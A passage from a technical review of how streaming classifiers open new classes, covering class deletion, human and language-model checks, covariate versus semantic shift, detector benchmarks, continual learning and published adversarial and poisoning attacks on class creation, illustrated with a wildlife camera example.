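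The deletion rule targets classes that compete for the same inputs, not isolated noise. In the earlier camera example, the glare reading opened its own class. On the next pass it would match that class perfectly and stay there, so the class would never shrink and IR-ART would keep it. But if a real hyena class lost two wrongly assigned lions, it would shrink and IR-ART would delete it.

Loosening the vigilance can also put a new species in the wrong class. Starting from 0.8, the vigilance falls below 0.75 after seven rounds. The new species in that example, with a match of 0.75, could then join class 1 if the method had deleted the species' own class. IR-ART also needs repeated passes over stored data, so it can't repair a stream that the system sees only once.

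PHIDA, by Masuyama and colleagues, makes its repairs during the stream. It removes stored nodes that have only one member or no link to other nodes, with some exceptions. To group the remaining nodes, it links nearby ones, uses the logarithm of each node's member count as its density, and adds the nodes from densest to sparsest. Each local peak in density starts a group. When a new node connects two groups, PHIDA merges them if the node's density is only slightly below the lower of their two peaks.

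Suppose two groups have peaks of 400 and 50 members. If a node with 40 members connects them, the fall from the smaller peak to that node is ln 50 − ln 40, or about 0.2, and the smaller group probably belongs to the larger one. If the connecting node has 2 members, the fall is about 3.2, which suggests two classes with a few stray inputs between them. PHIDA takes its cut-off from the largest gap among the falls it observes. A later step can combine whole groups but can't split one, so two species that share a group stay together.

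When Masuyama and colleagues removed this grouping, PHIDA produced many small clusters, and its adjusted Rand index was lower on 23 of the 24 changing streams. When they disabled only node deletion, the results changed little. Grouping mattered more than deletion on these benchmarks. But the experiment is a weak test of whether deletion protects against noise, because the scores compare clusters with true classes, and a fogged frame has no true class. Deleting single-member nodes would remove a class opened by glare, but it would also remove a class opened by the first image of an aardvark.

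Expiry has a similar drawback. MINAS drops inputs that stay in its memory longer than a set window, which removes rare species along with isolated noise. An established cluster that receives no inputs during the window moves to a "sleep memory" instead. If a new cluster later forms close to it, MINAS revives the old one and gives the new one the same label. MINAS can therefore recognise the returning wildebeest, unlike ECSMiner.

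### Checks by people and language models

A person can recognise a dirty lens from a single frame, which no cohesion test can do from the feature vectors alone. But having people check every flag is expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimate that labelling 0.5 per cent of 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day and need about 350 workers. They add that frequent false alarms annoy the experts who check them and make the system less credible. They include OLINDDA, ECSMiner and MINAS in a family of methods prone to false alarms.

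Buffers reduce the work of checking because a person can review groups instead of single inputs. In the running example, the 288 flagged frames might form two groups, one of aardvarks and one caused by the dirty lens. A version of MINAS asks a specialist to label only the centre of each new cluster. This reduced errors on the stream with 20 classes but increased them on the network stream. One likely reason for the increase is that the label stays fixed even if inputs from a second new class later join the cluster.

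Imran, Chawla and Castillo (2016), in *A Robust Framework for Classifying Evolving Document Streams in an Expert-Machine-Crowd Setting*, give people a larger role. They sort tweets about disasters into categories that an expert has defined, such as damage to infrastructure. They label the rest "miscellaneous", and these made up 18 to 46 per cent of the tweets in their eight datasets. Their algorithm, COD-Means, clusters the miscellaneous tweets along with the categorised ones. It penalises any result that separates tweets from the same category or joins tweets from different ones. The penalty doesn't apply to miscellaneous tweets, so they can join an existing category or form a new one. In each round, the algorithm also sets aside the tweets furthest from the centre of each cluster. The expert then uses the clusters to refine the list of categories.

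The researchers fixed the number of new clusters at four, so the algorithm proposes four whether or not the pile contains four new topics. They also asked crowd workers whether the tweets set aside from existing categories were mislabelled. At least three people judged each tweet, with 78 per cent agreement, so human checks also introduce errors. Imran and colleagues warn that long lists of narrow categories make such errors more likely, which is another reason to avoid opening too many classes.

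SynC-AL obtains the true labels of selected inputs during the stream. If these labels explain the gap between the two published sets of class counts for SynC, they removed far more of the excess classes on CUB than on Stanford Cars. They may do little to repair a class that has already split into many parts, unless the system also merges the parts that share a label.

A language model that accepts images could do a first check before a person sees the groups. It might describe a few frames from each group and set aside the groups it describes as fog or glare. SynC already uses a language model to build its features, but not to approve new classes. How much the check helps depends on whether the language model and the classifier make different mistakes. If both mistake a hartebeest for a wildebeest, the language model will approve the classifier's false merge.

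## When a change in conditions looks like a new class

A camera's frames can become unfamiliar because a new animal has arrived or because the conditions have changed. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) calls the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same, so a hyena photographed in infrared is still labelled a hyena. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes that had zero probability in training, such as the aardvark.

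Both kinds of shift can be sudden or slow. The infrared flash switches on at dusk, while many mountain hares turn white over several weeks. Sethi and Kantardzic use the term "concept drift" for changes over time in the joint distribution P(x, y) = P(y | x)P(x). Oliveira and colleagues use a separate term, "concept evolution", for the appearance of new labels. A system should respond to drift by adjusting its existing classes and to evolution by opening new ones.

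### Why one input is not enough

Suppose infrared images of hyenas and daytime images of a new species both have an average similarity of 0.72 to the hyena prototype, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A similarity of 0.68 is then equally probable under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that a frame shows the new species rather than a hyena in infrared.

A feature vector contains more information than one similarity, and infrared frames may differ from daylight frames in a characteristic direction. But if a system's training data included only daylight frames, with no aardvarks and no infrared images of hyenas, the system cannot distinguish the direction of a lighting change from that of a new species.

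Whether an input counts as a new class also depends on how broadly the known classes are defined. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a cat is new to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, but only an unusual member of a known class to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

### A spurious class at dusk

Suppose frames of known animals have an average similarity of 0.80 to their own prototypes, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the similarity threshold is 0.70. If the similarities follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of these frames fall below the threshold. At dusk the infrared flash lowers the average to 0.72 without changing the spread. About 34 per cent of the frames now fall below the threshold, although no new species has arrived.

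A buffer gives little protection here, because infrared frames of hyenas resemble one another. The camera collects ten false alarms in about 440 frames of known animals by day, but in only about 29 at night. The daytime false alarms are likely to be scattered, whereas ten similar hyena frames can pass a test for a compact group and open a spurious class.

The new prototype lies among the infrared images of hyenas, so the classifier also assigns it those that would have passed the original threshold. An ecologist reading the counts would see hyenas disappear every evening and an unknown species replace them until dawn. Lions and buffalo could get duplicate night-time classes in the same way.

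Gradual drift has the same effect more slowly. If the average similarity falls by 0.02 a week, the share of flagged frames rises from 2 per cent to 5, 12, 21 and then 34 per cent over four weeks. A prototype that moves with its members can follow this drift, but how well it does so depends on the update rule. Under the running average that DP-BOA uses, the prototype of a class with 1,000 members moves only a thousandth of the distance to each new member, so well-established classes adapt most slowly. TALON's step doesn't shrink as a class grows, so its prototypes can keep following the drift.

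### What many inputs can show

A system can better distinguish a change in conditions from a new class by examining a group of frames, including those it accepts, than by examining a single frame. In the example, accepted frames have an average similarity of 0.80 by day and about 0.75 after the lighting changes. A few dozen frames are enough to detect this drop without labels. If a distinctive new species arrives by day instead, more frames fall below the threshold, but the average similarity of accepted frames stays the same.

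Comparing classes also helps. If images of hyenas, lions and buffalo all become less similar to their prototypes at the same hour, the simplest explanation is a change in conditions. If only the wildebeest class changes, the classifier may be labeling hartebeest as wildebeest, or something may be affecting only wildebeest, such as the birth of calves.

This comparison can fail when a new species and new conditions appear at the same time. Aardvarks are nocturnal, so a camera will usually record its first one in infrared, where hyenas and buffalo also look unfamiliar. The system may then classify the aardvark's unfamiliar appearance as an effect of the lighting.

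### Detectors that react more to style than to class

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to measure semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. The known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and the new ones come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection gathered by the same process, so a detector cannot succeed by recognizing that the images come from a different source. They removed classes that contained a known class or belonged to one. They also removed classes that people could not tell apart from a known one, as with "violin" and "viola". The final set has 31,807 images of 637 classes.

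The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 networks. AUROC, the usual measure, is here the chance that a detector scores a random image of a known class as more familiar than a random image of a new class, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In the last three columns of the table, the known classes appear as corrupted photographs, artistic renditions or sketches, while the new classes are still ordinary photographs. This is called a "full-spectrum" test because shifted images of known classes still count as known.

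| Detector score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Highest cosine similarity | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

The cosine score ranks an ordinary photograph of a known class as more familiar than a photograph of a new class in about four out of five pairs. When the known image is a rendition, such as a drawing, the score ranks the new class as more familiar in nearly two-thirds of pairs. A system that opened classes for the least familiar inputs would therefore tend to open them for drawings of known objects before photographs of new ones.

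In another test, the researchers matched images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, as measured by a separate network. Three recent detectors still reacted more strongly to renditions of known classes than to new classes at the same distance. Even zooming in on a photograph can make it look less familiar to a detector. A network identified a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100 per cent confidence, and with 98 per cent confidence after the researchers zoomed in. Before the zoom, three detectors rated the photograph as more familiar than 99 per cent of the new-class images. Afterwards, they rated it as more familiar than only 84, 62 and 61 per cent of them.

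Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from learning. The researchers also applied the detectors to networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, so every score should be at chance. The detectors still rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while scores for images of new classes stayed near chance. This suggests that blur can cause a classifier to open a new class by mistake, whatever classes it has learned.

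The results don't transfer directly to a wildlife camera. ImageNet-OOD has no new classes of organisms, because their biological and everyday names overlap in confusing ways. A sketch is also a more drastic change than nightfall, and the 13 networks were trained with labels, unlike DINO. The corrupted photographs may be the closest match to bad weather or a poor lens, and even the best detector did only slightly better than guessing on them.

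Yang and colleagues also tested failure detection, where a detector should flag any image the classifier mislabels. The highest class probability worked best, with an AUROC of 86.9 per cent when the known images were ordinary photographs. Flagging a mislabelled infrared image of a hyena counts as a success in this test, but opening a new class for it would be an error.

### Unfamiliar features, uncertain labels and new classes

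Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small adjustments won't fix these detectors. Feature-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, while methods based on class scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

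In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, because the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. A detector using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each feature, reached an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

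They also estimated the best result any detector could get from a given set of features by training a linear classifier on features of both known and unknown images, which a real system could not do in advance. On ImageNet-OOD, even the features of a very large DINOv2 model, trained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5 per cent. This error comes from known and unknown images with indistinguishable features.

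Irrelevant features account for much of the remaining error. Across four smaller models, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others. In the camera example, a distance that ignored the effects of lighting might separate aardvarks from infrared hyenas, but the system would first have to learn which directions lighting affects.

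Li and colleagues' results are less discouraging for large pretrained models than the paper's title suggests. An unavoidable error of just over 5 per cent means the features contain most of the information needed to recognise these new classes. The system mainly lacks a basis for using some differences and ignoring others, which labels or information about the conditions could provide.

Outlier exposure, a popular intervention that trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, can make covariate shift harder to handle. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved detection on most of the semantic-shift benchmarks but reduced accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10 per cent. A network trained to be uncertain about unusual images is likely to be uncertain about infrared images of hyenas too. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a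 system should generalise to changed inputs or detect them, but a system that opens classes has to generalise across conditions and also detect new classes.

### Category discovery across domains

A domain is a set of conditions or a style, such as photographs or paintings. *HiLo* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2025) studies category discovery when the labelled images come from one domain and the unlabelled images, which include both known and novel classes, come from several. One of its benchmarks adds artificial corruptions to datasets whose classes are similar, and the other uses DomainNet, a collection of real images in several styles.

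HiLo takes features from two depths of a network. Early layers mostly record simple visual properties, such as texture and colour, while late layers record more abstract ones that help identify the object. Training reduces the mutual information between the two sets of features, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. The method also blends patches from labelled and unlabelled images and gradually introduces images from unfamiliar domains.

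HiLo outperformed the earlier category discovery methods on both benchmarks, but a large gap between domains remained. *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (Feng and Ge, 2025) reports that HiLo sorted 64.4 per cent of photographs correctly but only 42.1 per cent of paintings. The test was also easier than sorting a camera's images, because HiLo trains on the unlabelled images from the new domain before sorting them, and the number of classes is supplied or estimated in advance. Fixing that number prevents a method from opening a duplicate class for every species photographed at dusk.

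Feng and Ge's method, FREE, first estimates which domain an image comes from. It applies a Fourier transform, which splits the image into patterns of different frequencies, and uses their strengths (amplitudes) to measure style. An image whose amplitudes differ from those of the labelled images probably comes from a new domain. FREE then swaps low-frequency amplitudes between images from different domains that it predicts show the same class, so the network trains on that class in several styles. Swapping them at random instead can distort images from the new domain and make learning worse.

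A camera could use the same measurement to recognise infrared frames without a clock. But the amplitudes describe the whole image, including the animal, so if a species has a strong regular pattern, such as a zebra's stripes, or lives only in dense reeds, the method might misclassify the species as a new domain.

Wang, Hu and Han (2026) extend HiLo with two methods in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shifts*. HLPrompt adds learnable inputs to the regions that contain the main object, to reduce the background's influence. VLPrompt uses the link between images and text in CLIP. They report gains from both methods under artificial corruptions and real changes of domain. *HIDISC* (Rathore, Gupta and Banerjee, 2025) addresses a setting closer to the camera's, in which training includes no data from the new domain.

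### When learning moves the features

A system can also cause a shift itself, because training its network on a new class changes the feature vectors of old classes, even if the animals and lighting stay the same. Suppose hyenas have an average similarity of 0.80 to their stored prototype. If training turns the centre of the class by 26 degrees, in a direction unrelated to the variation among hyenas, the average falls to 0.80 × cos 26°, or about 0.72. The system then flags 34 per cent of hyenas, as it did when the lighting changed.

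In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) measured how well novelty detectors work inside networks that keep learning. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into 5, 10 or 20 groups, called tasks, and taught each network one task at a time. After each task, the classes learned so far counted as known and those still to come as novel. They tested more than 450 combinations of learning methods and detectors, running each three times.

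The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the tasks, for a detector that uses the highest class probability. The final column gives average accuracy on known classes with 20 tasks. Replay mixes stored examples of old classes into later training, LwF keeps the new network's outputs close to the old network's, and DynamicER adds parts to the network as it learns.

| Learning method | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks | Accuracy, 20 tasks |
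|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data so far | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| Replay | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 53.8% |
| iCaRL | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| LwF | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% | 35.6% |
| DynamicER | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 58.1% |

Detection gets worse when the network learns without access to all the old data. Dividing the classes into more tasks does not by itself make novelty harder to detect, since detection hardly changes in the first row. High accuracy doesn't prevent poor detection either. With 20 tasks, DynamicER has the best accuracy of the four incremental methods but the worst detection, close to guessing.

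Simple scores computed from the network's outputs were the most reliable across learning methods. Mahalanobis distance and other detectors that store feature statistics usually did worse, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to features changing as the network learns new tasks. The benchmark contributes to the problem by calculating statistics for each new task without recalculating those for earlier ones. Mahalanobis distance was also weak on ImageNet-OOD, where the networks were fixed, so changing features can't fully explain its poor performance. Mahalanobis distance did better with iCaRL than with training on all the data, possibly because iCaRL also classifies by distance to prototypes.

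Training methods can improve or worsen both abilities. With five tasks, iCaRL had an average accuracy of 62.9 per cent and an AUROC of 67.7 per cent. Outlier exposure reduced these to 25.5 and 58.2 per cent, while PixMix, which blends training images with fractal patterns, raised them to 66.3 and 70.5 per cent.

*MAND* (Im, Lim and Kim, 2026) reports a similar decline in recognising activities from body-worn cameras and motion sensors. A replay method's AUROC fell from 86.4 per cent when it learned eight activities at a time to 82.0 per cent when it learned two at a time, which required more rounds of training. MAND's score fell less, from 89.4 to 86.0 per cent. After each round, the method passes its stored examples through the current network again, so it compares new inputs with up-to-date reference values.

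A system that opens a class in an unlabelled stream may store only a prototype and no examples. It then cannot recalculate the prototype after the network changes, so later members of the class look unfamiliar and the system can open a duplicate class for them. Storing a few images of each new class would avoid this, but an image wrongly assigned to the class would affect every recalculation.

### Why incremental learning needs novelty detection

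Kim and colleagues developed a theory that links novelty detection to class-incremental learning. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, good class-incremental learning requires both good prediction within each task and good detection of inputs from outside the task, and the two together are sufficient. The connection is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a class into two factors. For class k in task j,

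P(class k of task j | x) = P(task j | x) × P(class k | task j, x)

Suppose the system learned lions and hyenas in one task and antelopes in another. For a hyena image, it might give "hyena" a probability of 0.95 among the classes of the right task but give that task a probability of only 0.60, so the overall probability of "hyena" is 0.57. To raise this figure, the part of the system that handles antelopes must detect the hyena as novel, since the classes of every other task are novel relative to its own.

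With 20 tasks, LwF detected novel classes better than DynamicER, although it was much less accurate. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the benchmark measures detection of future classes, whereas the factorisation concerns classes that the system has already learned in other tasks. The factorisation also doesn't address changed conditions. If every task's detector rejects an infrared image of a hyena, the system may open a new class for an animal it learned long ago.

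### Features that ignore conditions

The most direct remedy for covariate shift is to make the features less sensitive to it, for instance by training on greyscale, blurred or darkened copies of the labelled images. If infrared images of hyenas then stay close to the hyena prototype, the threshold can remain at 0.70.

Training a network to ignore a property can hide novel classes that differ from known ones mainly in that property. Sable and roan antelopes, for example, have a similar build, and coat colour is one of the clearest differences. If training removes colour from the features, a system with a class for the roan but not the sable is more likely to label a sable as a roan.

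Methods that separate domain from class can also hide species that appear only under certain conditions. HiLo is based on the intuition that domain and class are independent. Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in their theoretical analysis, but warn that standard training for domain invariance may suppress information about classes that correlate with a domain. If aardvarks appear only in infrared images, infrared helps identify them, and training that removes all traces of it may remove some of what identifies the species.

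Freezing the network prevents the shift caused by learning, but the system then can't learn differences that the original features miss, such as the shape of a hartebeest's face. A compromise is to protect only the parameters that matter for earlier tasks. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which this protection kept the old features stable enough for Mahalanobis distance to be useful.

### Recalibrating on recent inputs

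Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.62 would restore the 2 per cent false-alarm rate at night, but the system would miss more new species if it kept that threshold by day. If a new species had an average similarity of 0.65 to the nearest known class, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the system would detect 27 per cent of its frames instead of 84 per cent.

Recalibration without labels has a more serious weakness. Suppose the system sets the threshold to flag the least familiar 2 per cent of recent frames. If a new species makes up 5 per cent of those frames, the system can flag at most two-fifths of the species' images, however distinctive they are. That share shrinks as the new species becomes more common, so this remedy is most likely to hide a sudden influx of a new animal.

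A drift detector could limit recalibration to times when something relevant has changed. Sethi and Kantardzic's detector, MD3, counts how many inputs fall in the uncertain region near a class boundary. They argue that many changes in the inputs don't affect the classifier's answers and shouldn't raise an alarm. On their test streams, MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor only the features, and performed about as well as a detector with full access to labels. But hartebeest that fall well inside the wildebeest class would barely change the count. And if new animals land near a boundary, the alarm doesn't show whether the cause is a new species or a change in lighting.

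### Using the time, the camera and other sensors

With a time stamp, the system can use a threshold of 0.70 by day and 0.62 at night, and so keep its full ability to detect new species in daylight. If infrared lowers the similarity of every animal by the same 0.08, detection at night is just as good, because the new species with an average of 0.65 would fall to 0.57.

Infrared is unlikely to affect all species equally. It removes colour, so a species that differs from a known one mostly in colour may look about as similar to it as before, or more so, and could pass the lower threshold at night. A stronger rule, such as treating any group that appears only at night as an effect of lighting, would hide the aardvark. The same rule applied to individual cameras would hide a species that lives near only one of them.

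A second sensor can provide evidence that doesn't depend on lighting. The network in MAND combines camera and motion data into one set of class scores. Adding separate scores for each sensor, weighted by how reliable they seem for each input, raised AUROC from 86.8 to 89.4 per cent in the shortest sequence. Both versions used the same sensors, and the test used novel activities, not changed lighting, so the gain doesn't show how much a second sensor would help at dusk. A microphone might help a wildlife camera recognise a hyena in the dark, but not a new species that is silent or sounds like a known one.

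### Asking for a few labels

Labels can show whether unfamiliar inputs belong to a new class or to a known class under new conditions when similarity alone doesn't. For example, if an ecologist identifies ten infrared frames as hyenas, the system can add a night-time prototype to the hyena class instead of opening a new class.

The labelled frames may miss a new species in the same group. Suppose one frame in ten in a group of infrared images shows an aardvark and the rest show hyenas. The chance that ten randomly chosen frames all show hyenas is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the ecologist then labels the whole group "hyena", the aardvarks go into a known class and appear to have been checked by a person. Reducing this chance below 5 per cent takes 29 labels, or about 300 if only one frame in 100 shows an aardvark.

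If the features separate the two species at all, choosing frames from different parts of the group would make the ecologist more likely to see both. The system could also apply the ecologist's label only to the frames closest to the ones they checked, and keep the rest for later review.

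## Deliberate attacks on class creation

Blur and nightfall can cause false openings, and someone who profits from these errors can cause them deliberately. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that designers should assume, as cryptographers do, that an attacker knows how their system works.

### What an attacker could want

An attacker might flood a system with spurious classes until they fill its memory or use up its reviewers' time. An attacker might also try to get a novel input accepted as known, merge existing classes, or plant the first example of a class so that it captures later inputs, as the blurred hyena did.

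Experiments have shown that attackers can disguise novel inputs as known ones, merge existing groups, and make individual known inputs look novel. An attacker could use the last of these to flood a system that opens classes on the fly, but this is only an inference. Kloft and Laskov mention "red herring" attacks, in which junk data causes so many false alarms that the operators switch the detector off, but don't analyse them.

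The idea that an attacker could plant the first example of a new class is also an inference. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) traces a similar idea to work from 2008 and 2009 on "fringe" clusters, which an adversary places close to the edge of a real one. In a related experiment, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), researchers altered the training images of one class in ten so that a hidden pattern would disrupt the grouping. Adding the pattern to test images cut accuracy from 89.3 to 80.5 per cent and affected even classes whose training images were clean. That attack needs access to the training data, whereas planting an example would need only one input in the stream.

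### Disguising novel images as known ones

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that its method, OpenMax, could reject many adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. Later attacks succeeded against OpenMax. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) pointed out that open-set methods fail on adversarial images, and that defences against such images fail to recognise unknown classes.

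Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks in both directions on a network that knew 20 classes of small photographs and had to recognise 180 others as novel. Ranking the unaltered images by the network's highest class score gave an AUROC of 83 per cent. Altering the novel images to look familiar reduced this to 1 per cent, an almost complete reversal of the ranking, and altering the known images to look novel reduced it to 6 per cent. The attacker had full access to the network and knew which images were novel. Making every image look more familiar did much less damage because it largely preserved the ranking.

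The difference between the two attacks is larger than the AUROC figures suggest. With a simpler, one-step attack, the typical altered novel image scored as more familiar than 99 per cent of the original test images. The typical altered known image did not fall into the least familiar 1 per cent, so a system that opened classes only for images in that range would do so for fewer than half of the altered known images. Hiding a new class seems easier than creating a false one, at least with this score and a strict threshold.

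Defences recover only part of the loss. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested attacks that could change each pixel by about 3 per cent of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the highest class probability fell to 4 per cent when the attack made novel images look known, and to 28 per cent when it made known images look novel. Their defence takes the median score of 25 noisy copies of each image and rewards scores that vary little between copies. Its best version reached 59 per cent against both attacks on CIFAR-10, but no version exceeded 45 per cent on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Adding more noise made the detector more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

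An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to alter later images. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, added images of an unlisted class to the training set under the label of a listed one. On CIFAR-10, the network then assigned 93.4 per cent of new images from the unlisted class to that label. Accuracy on the listed classes was 93.0 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for clean networks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The experiment used every available training image of the unlisted class, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work with fewer images.

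The defence searches for an input that the network confidently assigns to a known class even though its features don't resemble those of any known class. It separated attacked from clean networks with an AUROC of 89 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 77 per cent on another ten-class set of photographs, but each comparison included only ten clean networks.

### Attacks on Fuzzy ARTMAP

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* studies a network that sees each training example once and then discards it. The researchers used images of handwritten digits (USPS and MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten letters (EMNIST-Letters). ARTMAP picks a single winning class, which gives ordinary attacks little information about how to change an image. The researchers therefore built a smooth approximation of that selection to guide their attack.

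Without a defence, the attack changed the network's answer for 100 per cent of the USPS and Fashion-MNIST images, 96 per cent of the letters and 89 per cent of the MNIST digits. These figures include only images that the network had labelled correctly. The attack could change each pixel by up to 35 per cent of the brightness range, which people would easily notice. The test images all belonged to known classes, so the experiment did not test the opening of classes for novel inputs.

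The usual defence is to train on altered images with their correct labels. But the network keeps changing during single-pass training, so images that fooled an early version may not fool the final one. The table gives accuracy under attacks aimed at the final network, averaged over image changes of 5 to 35 per cent of the brightness range. The last two columns give the number of boxes the network stores, several of which can share a label.

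| Dataset | No defence | Trained on attacks against an early version | Two-stage training | Boxes, no defence | Boxes, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 21.7% | 12.6% | 28.2% | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| MNIST | 61.5% | 14.8% | 64.5% | 56,000 | 89,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 14.9% | 41.3% | 57,000 | 121,000 |
| EMNIST-Letters | 37.1% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 114,000 | 228,000 |

Training against an early version made the network more vulnerable on all four datasets. The same defence appeared to help on two of them in a weaker test, which used altered images designed to fool a different network. Accuracy in that test rose from 48.4 to 63.8 per cent on USPS and from 79.8 to 82.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, the best results of any defence.

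Two-stage training generates new altered images as the network changes and trains it only on those it misclassifies, starting with small changes and moving on to larger ones. It had the best average on every dataset, but gained only about 3 points on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters. On USPS, with changes of up to 30 per cent, it still classified only 5.4 per cent of images correctly. It also roughly doubled the number of boxes on three datasets. The undefended network already stored 114,000 boxes for 124,800 training letters, so this defence uses up memory much as a flood of spurious classes would.

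### Crowded boxes and reversed match scores

The researchers identified two side effects of adversarial training on USPS. In the first, which they call separation collapse, boxes with different labels come to overlap more. The smallest separation between any two such boxes fell from 0.036 to 0.008. This measure reflects closeness as well as overlap, because for two boxes that each hold a single image, it equals the average difference between their pixels. It also depends only on the closest pair. The number of boxes rose from 6,058 to 11,434, which more than tripled the number of pairs, and that alone would probably have lowered the minimum.

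To prevent the collapse, the researchers added a rule that opens a new box whenever stretching an old one would cause too much overlap. At strict settings, the rule rejected every stretch and did no better than ordinary training on fresh attacks. At a looser setting, it allowed 23 per cent of stretches, and average accuracy fell from 26.2 to 11.9 per cent.

The second side effect matters more for novelty detection because it changes the match score, which the classifier compares with the vigilance threshold. Before adversarial training, clean images had an average match of 0.997 and altered ones 0.987, and the match score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 72 per cent. After training on the altered images that had fooled the network, the averages were 0.968 for clean images and 0.983 for altered ones. The AUROC fell to 38 per cent, which means that in about 62 per cent of pairs of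 one clean and one altered image, the altered image had the higher match.

Before training, a threshold of 0.992 would have accepted the average clean image and rejected the average altered one. After training, it would reject both, and lowering it to 0.975 would accept the average altered image but still reject the average clean one. A system that opened classes for poor matches would then tend to open them for clean images first.

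The learning rule helps explain the reversal. An altered image that opens its own box matches that box perfectly, and one that stretches an existing box keeps the match it already had. But the larger box matches the clean images inside it less well. The researchers conclude that users must recalibrate any rejection threshold after adversarial training. They measured the reversal with altered images of known digits, so its effect on novel classes is still unknown.

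### Moving a class a little at a time

A system that learns from the inputs it accepts gives an attacker another option. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that flags any input further than a fixed radius from the mean of recent inputs. An attacker can send inputs that the detector accepts but that pull the mean in one direction, until a harmful input falls inside the radius. Genuine inputs pull the mean back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs and the detector accepts all the genuine ones, the average displacement of the mean, measured in radii, is at most

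ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the inputs can shift the boundary by at most 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 15 per cent can shift it by at most 0.18. Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 genuine web requests and 20 kinds of attack, which lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. They then simulated one attack that was predicted to need 15.2 per cent, and it failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16 per cent.

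Reaching such a share would take many inputs on a busy website but could take few for a rare class. If a species accounts for one input in 1,000 and an attacker adds an equal number of inputs that the system accepts as that species, the attacker controls half of the class. The same formula then allows a displacement of a full radius. A mean over all past inputs is much harder to move, except in a new class with few members.

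### Malware: new families and disguised old ones

Analysts sort malicious programs into families with shared code or behaviour. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes the appearance of new families from the modification of old ones. These are the semantic and covariate shifts of the camera example, but here an opponent chooses them. The paper also cites an industry figure of more than 300,000 Windows malware detections a day. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels usually arrive late, which limits detectors that watch for a rise in errors.

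A method in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) detected disguised versions of six families with 92.08 per cent accuracy. But it requires each program's family to be known beforehand, so it can't distinguish a disguised old family from a new one. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) treats distance from every known family as a reason to consult an analyst.

Attackers can also disrupt the search for new malware families. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups programs by behaviour. They set it to merge two groups whenever any member of one was close enough to any member of the other. Adding carefully chosen programs equal to 2 per cent of the data reduced 40 groups to 5, and adding 5 per cent left a single group. The attack was weaker on more recent malware and assumed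 that the attacker knew all the data and settings. Dual-vigilance Fuzzy ART may have a similar weakness, since a chain of inputs can join two of its classes.

Randomly generated programs each formed their own group and left the other groups intact. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a flood of spurious classes. It suggests that such classes are easy to create, and that they burden memory and reviewers more than they damage the existing classes.

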